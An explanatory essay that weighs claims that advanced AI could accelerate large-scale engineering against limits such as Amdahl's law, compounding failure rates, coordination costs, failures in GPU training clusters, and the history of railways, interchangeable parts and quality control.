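# Could advanced AI accelerate engineering at scale, and what limits it?

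## The claim that AI would speed up large-scale engineering

Engineering at scale means making a system work reliably when it has very many parts, users, sites or builders, and not only as a prototype. It is a different job from invention, and often a longer one. An engineer with a design for a small spray pump can build a working one at a bench in an afternoon. To supply a few hundred million households, a company needs a machine that assembles the pump continuously. In *The Platform*, the engineer Eric Drexler mentions machines of this kind that can make more than 300 million units of a single product a year, or nearly ten every second. These machines are complex and can make only that one product. Even with a better pump design, somebody has to design the machine, feed it parts that all match to the same tolerance, catch the faulty pumps and get the good ones into shops, none of which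 is needed to build a single pump at a bench.

People learned to solve the problems of large-scale engineering partly by inventing machines and partly by inventing ways to work together: the factory, the technical standard, the hierarchy of managers, and systems engineering, which means planning a large system as a whole before anyone builds its parts. The question is whether a generally capable AI would do the same, and what would slow it. A generally capable AI is one that can do most of the intellectual work skilled people do, including planning and organising. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) defines the more familiar term artificial general intelligence similarly, but its definition covers most of what a skilled human can do, which seems to include manual work. The narrower definition used here leaves open whether robots could weld, dig or drive as well as the AI could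 plan.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, has argued that a vast population of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) would probably invent technology "radically faster than humans could on our own". She thinks that a year or two into the process, they would probably have things like spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. *The missing half of ai futurism debates*, from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes her and splits the reasoning into two steps. It finds the first step quite plausible: automating AI research would soon produce AIs far beyond human experts. The second step is getting from very able AIs to finished technology, and much of that step is engineering at scale.

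### Drexler's five stages

Drexler makes a related claim but breaks the work into parts that are easier to examine. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his essays that he edited from drafts by the AI model Claude, defines "implementation capacity" as the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and later adapt complex systems at scale. When Drexler writes that AI "can" do something, he means that it eventually could, as it becomes more capable and more general, and he regards the date as secondary. The claims that follow are therefore his expectations, not findings about current systems.

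Designers turn a loose description of goals into a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough to build and test against. They then compare several ways of meeting it. Drexler expects AI to help people clarify vague aims through conversation, and to propose designs that draw on basic principles and earlier work. Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* describes how this might work in a large software project. Today users and developers consult each other in long rounds, one after another. AI systems could hold many of those conversations at once, merge the requirements, check them for contradictions and immediately offer workable options.

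During development, engineers test and redesign a prototype until it becomes a full working system. Drexler expects AI to build and test prototypes faster and to use the resulting data to correct the design. Programmers can in principle prove mathematically that software meets its specification, but the work is often too expensive and complex. Drexler expects AI that is good at both programming and formal mathematics to write the code and the proof together, and a computer can then check the proof.

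In Drexler's scheme, production covers physical goods. AI would cut its cost through robots and by designing special-purpose machines, like the one that assembles the pumps, that are faster and cheaper than robots. These machines must themselves be designed and developed, so gains in those stages would also improve production. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler describes a further feedback loop in which better robots lead to higher demand, lower costs and more training data, which make the robots more useful still, and the effects compound as robots spread through supply chains.

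Deployment means distributing the product, connecting it to what people already have, and getting it into use. Drexler thinks people would give direction while AI did most of the work, including transport, assembly and setup. Users would not need most of the training because the systems could explain how they work in conversation. Adaptation means changing the product based on how it works in use. AI would monitor performance, recognise problems and collect feedback. Fixing a problem may take a small software change or another full round of design, development, production and deployment, with AI speeding up each stage again.

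He says the sketch is simplified. In these essays, he does not estimate how a real project's time or money is divided among the stages. This division matters because faster design saves little time if deployment takes most of the years.

### The argument and where it is open to attack

The stages describe where AI would help. To conclude that the help would add up to much faster engineering at scale, one needs four premises:

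1. People made large systems work by applying general reasoning to organisation as well as to machines.
2. An AI with that ability could do the same.
3. It would have more workers, more speed and more memory than people have.
4. No other limit binds so tightly that these advantages fail to matter.

Drexler supports the premise about people by pointing to how institutions, meaning lasting arrangements of rules, roles and practices, run ambitious projects. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and monitoring reveals problems so that planners can revise. Nobody in such a project understands all of it, yet spacecraft have reached the Moon. The example is good evidence that organisation matters, but weaker evidence about where the organisation came from. If people developed their institutions mainly through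 decades of trial, accident and imitation, then reasoning was only part of the cause, and an AI that reasons faster would still have to wait for the results of trials.

Drexler moves directly from human institutions to AI, since the roles already exist and AI systems could fill them. Several models would compete to write and criticise plans, people with AI advisers would choose among them, and specialised systems would carry out the parts. This supports the claim that AI could fit into existing kinds of institution. The case for inventing new kinds needs more support, and for that he offers mainly the parallel consultations described above. A separate objection is that the AI may lack the information it needs. Much of the knowledge in a trade is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and often cannot state it. Customers, too, may not know what they want until they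 see it. An AI that reasons as well as a good engineer could therefore still quickly build the wrong thing.

The claim about more workers has the most support from present practice, because a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' daily work per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. Sixteen agents may not accomplish sixteen times as much as one, since among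 people the effort of coordinating work grows with the number of workers. Wei Dai, a writer on AI, has argued that AIs with shared goals would avoid much of that effort, but copies of one model may also share its mistakes.

Most of the objections dispute the premise that no other limit would hold engineering back. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, argues that intelligence is not the main bottleneck in many problems. He represents the things that slow down any scientific or engineering challenge as a pie chart with five slices, one of which is the need for deep intelligence. In a large project, the others could include checking that the finished system meets its specification, building factories, and waiting for regulatory approval. Some physical tests also have to run for months because the failures they look for take months to appear. Rival firms in a hurry may skimp on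 the checking and have failures later as a result.

Drexler argues that people overrate existing obstacles because they see them more clearly than the ways around them. If AI cannot do a whole job, firms can split the job and automate the parts. If a manufacturer refuses to change, a more agile competitor can take its place in the supply chain, because suppliers and customers deal only with its inputs and outputs. Firms can design products to comply with regulations from the start, or move the work to another country. One of his examples has already happened. The difficulty of designing proteins held up work on very small devices for a long time, until AI methods got around it.

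AI did bypass an obstacle in the protein case, but that obstacle was intellectual, the kind anyone would expect AI to help with. The case is weak evidence about obstacles that consist of waiting. A competitor that replaces a slow manufacturer also needs a plant, money and customers. The argument relies on competition to remove slow firms but doesn't account for how a race might affect the quality of the work.

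### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much the leftover steps matter. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only in those parts that the processors can share. The same arithmetic holds for any job whose steps follow one another. Let f be the share of the original time that goes to steps AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which it speeds them up. The whole job then goes faster by the factor

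S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the share of the time that AI doesn't affect, and f/s is what remains of the rest after AI speeds it up. In a 100-week project, intellectual work might take 90 weeks and waiting for tests and permits the other ten. If AI made the intellectual work ten times faster, the project would take 19 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI did that work instantly, f/s would be zero, but the project would still take ten weeks, so S could not exceed ten however much the AI improved.

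Drexler uses the same proportion as a reason for optimism. He writes that a production system that is 90% automated could multiply human effort about tenfold, and that focusing on the remaining tenth misses how disruptive this would be. Tenfold is a large gain, but it is a gain in effort, and Amdahl's law is about elapsed time. A firm whose engineers have to do only a tenth of their old work on each project can run ten projects with the staff it used to need for one, but each project still takes as long as its slowest test. That duration matters more to someone waiting for one new power grid.

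The formula also takes f as given, whereas Drexler's bypasses are ways to raise it by reorganising a job so that fewer steps need a person or involve waiting. And it treats every step as indispensable. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), gives a more general model, in which AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The share and the productivity correspond roughly to f and s. Amdahl's law is the severe case of this model, in which more of one step can never make up for less of another.

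Something similar happens in whole economies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points to healthcare, education and construction, which have been hard to make more efficient. Cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for what these sectors provide, so the sectors' relative prices have risen, and they take up more of people's income and slow economic growth. On this view, automating most tasks has a very different effect from automating all of them. Any forecast of the overall speed-up assumes a value of f, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

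### What agents can do in late 2026

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, which expresses ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR released its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2023 the figure for GPT-4 was four minutes, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*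 (Lee, 2026).

METR warns against taking the long horizons literally. The human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. Even on the older set, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was 5 to 66 hours, partly because the set had few very long tasks, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes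 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. On OpenAI's own research tasks of two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. These times are shorter than METR's partly because METR times a generally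 skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. All these figures come from programming and AI research, so they apply far more to design and development than to production or deployment.

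## Why systems that work when small fail when large

An AI agent that finishes half of its week-long tasks is useful to a programmer who can check the result and try again. A large project contains hundreds of such tasks, many of which build on earlier ones. If ten of them must all succeed on the first attempt, and each has an even chance, the whole set succeeds about once in a thousand tries. The same arithmetic applies to bolts and valves, and it is the simplest reason why something that works on a bench can fail in a factory or across a country.

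### Failures compound

Take a system of n parts, each of which works with probability p. If the system needs every part, and the parts fail independently of one another, the chance that the whole system works is

R = pⁿ

If a system needs all of its 1,000 parts and they fail independently, parts that each work 99.9% of the time give it a reliability of about 37%. Parts that work 99.99% of the time raise that to about 90%. How much the better parts help depends on the size of the system. In a device with ten parts, they raise reliability from 99.0% to 99.9%, which few customers would notice. In a machine with 10,000 parts, they raise it from about 0.005% to 37%.

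Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model on the same multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one kind of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

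E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. If a product takes twenty tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 preserve about 82% of its value and workers with a q of 0.95 only 36%. A firm in this model can't make up for poor work with more workers, because two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. Skilled workers are therefore worth most alongside other skilled workers, and they take on products with more steps.

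Kremer presents the model as consistent with broad facts, such as the huge income gaps between countries, but grants that each fact may have other causes. Empiricrafting, which is written by economists, finds the logic convincing for tasks but less so for firms and whole countries. It also asks whether AI would remove weak links by automating them or lead firms to build even more complex products. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, foolproof work, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Running more copies of an AI is enough to speed up foolproof work, while O-ring work needs copies that make fewer mistakes.

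Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, linked to Jones's work in a comment published in a debate between the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky. Shulman wrote that minds with a lower error rate per step could plausibly have "very superlinear effects" in programming, engineering and management, among other fields. By the figures for R, he would be right about jobs with many steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold multiplies the chance of success by about 8,000 for a job of 10,000 steps, but barely changes it for a ten-step job.

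Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish. If it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it reaches success rate s on tasks of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At a 50% success rate, 99% accuracy per step gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. A test that measures only single steps would record a gain of less than one percentage point. The formula also shows how far a 50% time horizon is from the reliability that large systems need. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent with an even chance on a 40-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

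In practice the error rate was not constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words in turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned in writing first, and GPT-5, then the best, managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. It therefore seems that better training can remove the additional decline in accuracy, but even with a constant error rate, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps.

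The usual engineering answer to compounding is redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. They gave each move to a separate agent call and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

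pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With 99% accuracy and a lead of four votes, an error gets through about once in 100 million steps, so a million steps in a row would nearly always succeed. Their system did finish the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models. However, the puzzle's steps were defined in advance, and few engineering projects come already divided into a million steps with one correct answer each. Voting also works only where the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one, and copies that share a mistake will vote for it together. Partly for this reason, the researchers discarded badly formatted answers, which tended to signal shared errors.

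### Links multiply

The formula for R treats the parts as separate, but in most large systems the parts affect one another, and so do the people who build them. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500. If every pair has something to settle, the effort of coordinating their work grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

Suppose everybody in a group of n people works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that coordinating with each other member. Each person then has 40 − (n − 1)/2 hours left for the work itself. In total, 40 people have 820 hours left, 60 people have 630, and 80 people have 40. The half-hour is invented, but if each pair needs any fixed amount of time, the total rises, peaks and then falls as the group grows. Economists call the falling part a diseconomy of scale.

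Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. The newcomers have to learn the system from colleagues who are already behind, and each newcomer increases the amount of communication the team needs. The law is weaker where workers hardly need to talk to each other, as in picking fruit. Strange Loop Canon's *Death by a Thousand Meetings* adds that any team can take in only so much information, so a large firm struggles both because it has more teams and because each team has more to keep track of. It recommends giving small teams the freedom to work alone.

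If 1,000 people all talk to each other, there are 499,500 links between them. If they instead form 100 teams of ten, and only the leaders talk across teams, there are 4,500 links inside teams and 4,950 among leaders. The total of 9,450 is about 2% of the original number. Each leader still has 108 links, which is too many for most people. Grouping the leaders into tens, and linking only the ten heads of those groups, reduces the total to 4,995 and leaves nobody with more than 27. Small teams work only if the product can be divided in the same way, into modules that teams can build separately and that connect through interfaces, which are sets of agreed rules.

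The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in *The architecture of complexity* (1962) that complex systems nearly always have this layered form. He gave the example of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if a customer interrupts him before he finishes. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. The study notes *Architecture of Complexity* state that with a 1% chance of interruption per part, Hora is about 4,000 times as productive. However, Tempus has to place roughly 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora 1,200, which makes the factor closer to 2,000.

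Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because the parts of a module affect one another much more than they affect the rest of the system. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this assumption "a little optimistic", since the connections between modules are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. The figure of 9,450 links depends on the same assumption. If a change to one team's module can disrupt another's unnoticed, the two teams need to talk, but they are separated in the organisation chart.

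### Rare events become routine

A failure that happens once every five years hardly matters to someone with one machine, but someone who runs 100,000 machines will see one about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the networks inside AI data centres, cites a similar estimate for a training job on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Even if each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, the job would have its first failure in under half an hour. The chips in such a job usually work in step, so a single fault stops the rest.

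Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the stops. Automated recovery handled nearly all the stops, and useful training still took up more than 90% of the time.

Meta's more recent paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, twice the size of the Llama 3 cluster. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, again 78% of them from hardware. It spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, an improvement on the smaller cluster. Faulty computation in the GPUs had been the leading cause of interruptions until engineers reduced it to fourth place, and memory faults then became the leading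 cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result at the company behind TikTok, with up to 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

Newer parts don't necessarily fail less often. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted jobs, cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

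The hardest faults to find are those that give no signal. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, the visible damage was that 32 consecutive values, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly became enormous. An engineer with a single server might never see such a fault, and would have little reason to build a tool to detect it.

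### Behaviour changes with size

Stopping the whole training job after each failure works with 32,000 GPUs but not with 100,000. At the smaller size, Meta's engineers could replace the broken machine and restart from the last saved copy, losing only 3–5% of training time. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting also takes longer, up to ten minutes, partly because the time needed to set up connections rises from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds with 98,000. A ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

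They responded by splitting the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When one group has a fault and restarts, the others keep training. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The amount of data now varies from step to step, which might have harmed the trained model, so they tested for this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. They found no significant harm, but the full-size run costs too much to repeat as a check, which is a common problem in large-scale engineering.

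Some effects are negligible in small systems but serious in large ones. Meta found with Llama 3 that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save their work, the data centre's power draw can change suddenly by tens of megawatts, straining the grid. In *Scaling False Peaks* (2022), the software consultant Kevlin Henney argues more generally that each way of scaling works up to a point and then needs replacing. He notes that Amazon could not run on bigger versions of the spreadsheets a small business uses. His piece is an opinion essay, but the Meta case fits its argument well.

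A chemical reaction that gives off heat can be safe in a flask but overheat uncontrollably in a tank. The reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, while the vessel loses heat through its wall. A vessel ten times larger in every direction holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each square metre of wall must carry away ten times as much heat. Engineers can calculate this effect and add cooling coils, but they still build a pilot plant of intermediate size because mixing, impurities and deposits on the pipes are harder to predict than heat.

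In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have both complex interactions, in which faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, in which one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices add more interactions, so redundancy reduces risk less than calculations suggest.

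Critics replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both properties but few accidents. They also objected that the properties are hard to measure, so almost any accident can be made to fit. Temperature readings downstream of the valve hinted at the leak, and an AI system that weighed every instrument at once might have found it in minutes. But if Perrow is right, having AI control more of the equipment at greater speed also makes a plant more tightly coupled.

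### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher, has spent decades collecting data on how large projects turn out. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations. Of these projects, 91.5% ran over budget, over schedule or both, and the mean cost overrun was 62%. Among IT projects, 18% went more than 50% over budget, and the average overrun in that group was 447%.

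His co-author Alexander Budzier has newer figures from more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. Half came in on or under budget, 8% were also on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits (reported in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure*, 2026).

These numbers measure results against promises, and a project can miss its promises without being a failure. The Sydney Opera House was very late and far over budget, but few people in Sydney would now wish it had not been built. Promoters may also set the first budget low on purpose. The review quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, on digging a hole so big that the city has to find the money to fill it. Outsiders cannot freely inspect the database, and Budzier runs a consultancy that advises on such projects. Benefits are especially hard to judge. Flyvbjerg and Dirk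 Bester analysed 2,062 public projects in 104 countries (described in Conversable Economist, 2021) and used first-year demand, such as traffic on a new road, as a proxy for lifetime benefits. The headline percentages also don't compare large projects with small ones, so they cannot show that size causes projects to miss their promises.

More planning may help. Budzier says that most projects spend 3–5% of their cost on planning, while those that meet all their promises spend 20–30%. If the extra planning causes their success, AI could make a real difference, since planning is mostly intellectual work and AI would make it cheaper. But very few projects meet all their promises, and those that do may have been easier to plan. Flyvbjerg and Gardner also advise building from small repeated units, so that a team improves with each one and benefits from the learning curve, the fall in unit cost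 as total production grows. Neither remedy would help where the promoters wanted a low forecast.

### What better reasoning could relieve

AI is most promising for coordination, because teams coordinate mostly by exchanging information. An AI that could read every team's specifications and changes might notice a conflict between two modules before either team did, and could suggest better places to divide the system. It would still miss connections that nobody had recorded or measured.

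Better reasoning addresses only part of the compounding problem. It lowers the error rate of calculations, code and plans, which is where Shulman's remark applies most strongly. The failure rate of a weld or a memory chip depends on materials and manufacture as well as design. Spare parts and repeated checks can make up for unreliable components, but they require extra resources. For example, requiring one answer to lead by four votes takes at least four agent calls for every step.

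Meta's redesign raised useful time from 44% to 80% on the same kind of hardware, which shows how much thought alone can do about frequent failures. But its engineers first had to learn how often the parts failed by running them. To be 95% confident that a network link lasts five years on average, an engineer needs about 15 link-years of running without a failure. A thousand links provide that in less than six days, as long as the failure rate stays constant. If the links wear out in their third year, a six-day test will not reveal it, however many links are tested. Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing with heat or vibration, but only if they already know what causes the wear.

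Similarly, AI could speed up work on some changes of behaviour with size more than others. Where the physics is known, as with the heat in the tank, AI could do the calculation and search for a better vessel far faster than people do. To learn how deposits build up on the pipes over a year, however, engineers may have to build the larger plant and run it for a year. By Amdahl's law, that year limits the speed-up of the whole project.

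## How people developed institutions for working at scale

Some limits on large systems are physical. For example, a chemical plant may have to run for a year before its faults appear. Many other limits have been organisational, and people removed them by changing who decides what, who reports to whom and how closely each part must match the drawing. The dates of these changes give a rough idea of how long such a change takes and what delays it. A generally capable AI could shorten the delay a great deal if most of it came from having to think of the solution, but better reasoning would help less if the delay came from mill owners who doubted the advice or dockers who stood to lose their jobs.

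### Railways and the organisation chart

On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad collided head-on on a single track in Massachusetts, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), traces modern American management to the company's response. The line was more than 150 miles long, too long for one person to supervise, and without a telegraph nobody could warn a driver that another train was late. Within two months the directors had split the line into three divisions, each with its own managers for track, trains and engines. They also set up a headquarters to oversee the divisions and gave conductors written rules for what to do when a train fell behind.

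The New York and Erie Railroad was about three times as long and employed several thousand people. Daniel McCallum, a bridge engineer, took charge of its operations in 1854. He noticed a diseconomy of scale: big railways moved freight at a higher cost per mile than small ones. In his 1856 report to the shareholders, he explained that almost any system will work on a 50-mile line, because the superintendent can be out on the track every day and knows each employee personally, but that nobody can manage a 500-mile line this way.

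By then the Erie had the telegraph, which carried reports of delays and accidents almost as they happened. *Big data in the age of the telegraph* (Rosenthal, 2013) explains that the company had difficulty using these reports. One late train on a single track could delay many others, and no manager could rework all the schedules alone. McCallum therefore gave authority over daily running to the superintendents of the five divisions, who were closest to the events. They sent him hourly, daily and monthly reports, from which he calculated figures such as the cost of moving a ton one mile and the average load per car. The board used these figures to compare routes. Every employee answered to one immediate superior, and the reports were meant to reveal both mistakes and who had made them.

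McCallum had the arrangement drawn as a tree, with the board at the roots and the divisions as branches. It is probably the first modern organisation chart. In *The Organizational Chart as a Meta-Idea*, Kohn calls the organisation chart an idea that spurs new ideas.

Herbert Simon's work explains why such an arrangement helps. People can take in only a small part of a complex situation, so they build institutions that divide up attention and knowledge. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute develops this into a general account of institutions as information processing. Large institutions rely on what it calls coarse-grainings, summaries that keep a few features of a situation and discard the rest. A price is one, since a buyer can act on it without knowing how the goods were made. The cost per ton-mile is another. Because it omits nearly everything that happened on the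 railway, a board with limited time could use it but could also miss something important.

The Erie's methods did not spread on merit alone. Its engine drivers went on strike over McCallum's rules in 1854 and 1856. *Making of the New York and Erie Railroad organizational diagram* quotes historians who date both his resignation and the company's failure to 1857 and suspect that the printed chart sold badly. Chandler, who made the chart famous, had never seen it and relied on a detailed advertisement in a trade journal. But other companies were working on the same problem, and *Managing Big Business* credits the Erie, the Baltimore & Ohio and the Pennsylvania with establishing the basic structure of the American corporation between 1850 and 1880. According to History Matters' *Marshall Kirkman Dissects the Science of Railroads*, the new methods were standard by the 1880s, about forty years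 after the collision.

Historians disagree about why companies adopted managerial hierarchies. *Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization* summarises his argument that they replaced markets where they were more profitable. McCallum admitted that a very lucrative business could pay dividends under the loosest management, so the pressure to improve can't have been strong everywhere. *The Chandlerian Panopticon* puts more weight on the use of railway records to watch the workforce. The two accounts are compatible, because a report that shows which route is costly also shows who is running it. But they imply different obstacles to adoption. If the only gain is efficiency, people need only to understand the method, but if companies also gain control over their workers, some people will resist even when they understand it.

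Railroads were slower to improve safety than accounting. Charles Minot of the Erie Railroad sent the first American train order by telegraph in 1851. Twenty years later, according to American Heritage, a New England line still advertised "No Trains Run by Telegraph" to reassure passengers, and the superintendent of the Eastern Railroad of Massachusetts was little more receptive to the practice. In August 1871 an Eastern express hit the back of a stopped local train at Revere, killing about thirty people. Only one railroad in the state then used the air brake, which George Westinghouse had introduced two years earlier. Many American managers resented suggestions that their operating practices were at fault, and reform came largely through regulation. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893.

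### Interchangeable parts

Eighteenth-century gunsmiths filed each part of a musket to fit the parts around it, so a part from one musket would not fit another. If a part broke in the field, the army needed a skilled armourer to repair it. From the 1760s, French artillery officers wanted uniform weapons. In 1785 the gunsmith Honoré Blanc let Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, assemble musket locks from parts picked at random. But France gave up the method early in the nineteenth century. Ken Alder, in *Engineering the Revolution* (1997), attributes this more to a political struggle over control of gun-making than to technical failure.

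The American government took up the idea of interchangeable parts and funded it for decades. In 1798, Eli Whitney contracted to deliver 10,000 muskets in about two years. He took more than ten, and the parts still didn't interchange. John Hall succeeded at the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, where in 1826–27 a government commission mixed the parts of a batch of his rifles and found that the rifles could be reassembled.

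Hall used fixtures, special machines and dozens of gauges. He positioned each part in its machines from a single reference point and checked it against a master, which stops errors from accumulating. Suppose a worker copies each new part from the last one, with a typical random error of 0.01 mm. After 100 copies, the parts will typically be off by 0.1 mm, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If the worker compares every part with the same master, the hundredth part is no worse than the first.

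This precision was expensive, and many armourers hated the new discipline. Merritt Roe Smith, in *Harpers Ferry Armory and the New Technology* (1977), describes how, in 1830, a dismissed worker shot dead a superintendent who had tried to impose it. Private industry had less reason to pursue precision. David Hounshell, in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), found that Singer's workers were still filing sewing machine parts to fit in 1880, when the company was making about half a million machines a year. Good marketing and cheap enough fitters made up for the imprecision.

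Much of the skill travelled with people. When Britain bought American machinery for its Enfield armoury in the 1850s, it also hired James Burton, formerly of Harpers Ferry, to set it up. Henry Leland learned precision work at the Springfield Armory and at a toolmaker before he built cars at Cadillac. In 1908 British officials took three Cadillacs apart, mixed the parts and had mechanics rebuild three working cars.

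Ford's moving assembly line of 1913 depended on this precision, since a worker who has to stop and file a part holds up everybody after him. Within a year, the labour needed to assemble a chassis fell from about twelve and a half hours to just over an hour and a half. The work was so unpleasant that Ford had to hire several people a year for each job, and in January 1914 the company roughly doubled its basic pay to five dollars a day. The assembly line came 128 years after Blanc's demonstration. Unlike in the railway case, much of that time went into learning how to make parts precisely enough, which required better machine tools, steel and gauges.

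### Statistical quality control

Interchangeable parts only need to be close enough to the drawing, so a factory has to decide when a deviation calls for action. At the telephone maker Western Electric, inspectors were finding faulty equipment after the company had already paid to make it, and workers who adjusted their machines after each poor result often made matters worse. In May 1924, Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the company, wrote a memo of about a page proposing a way to decide when to act.

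Over-adjusting a machine makes its output more variable. Suppose a machine is set correctly but its output varies randomly around the target with variance σ². If the operator corrects the setting after each part by the full size of the last deviation, each new part is off by its own random error minus the previous part's. The variance doubles to 2σ², and the standard deviation rises by about 41%.

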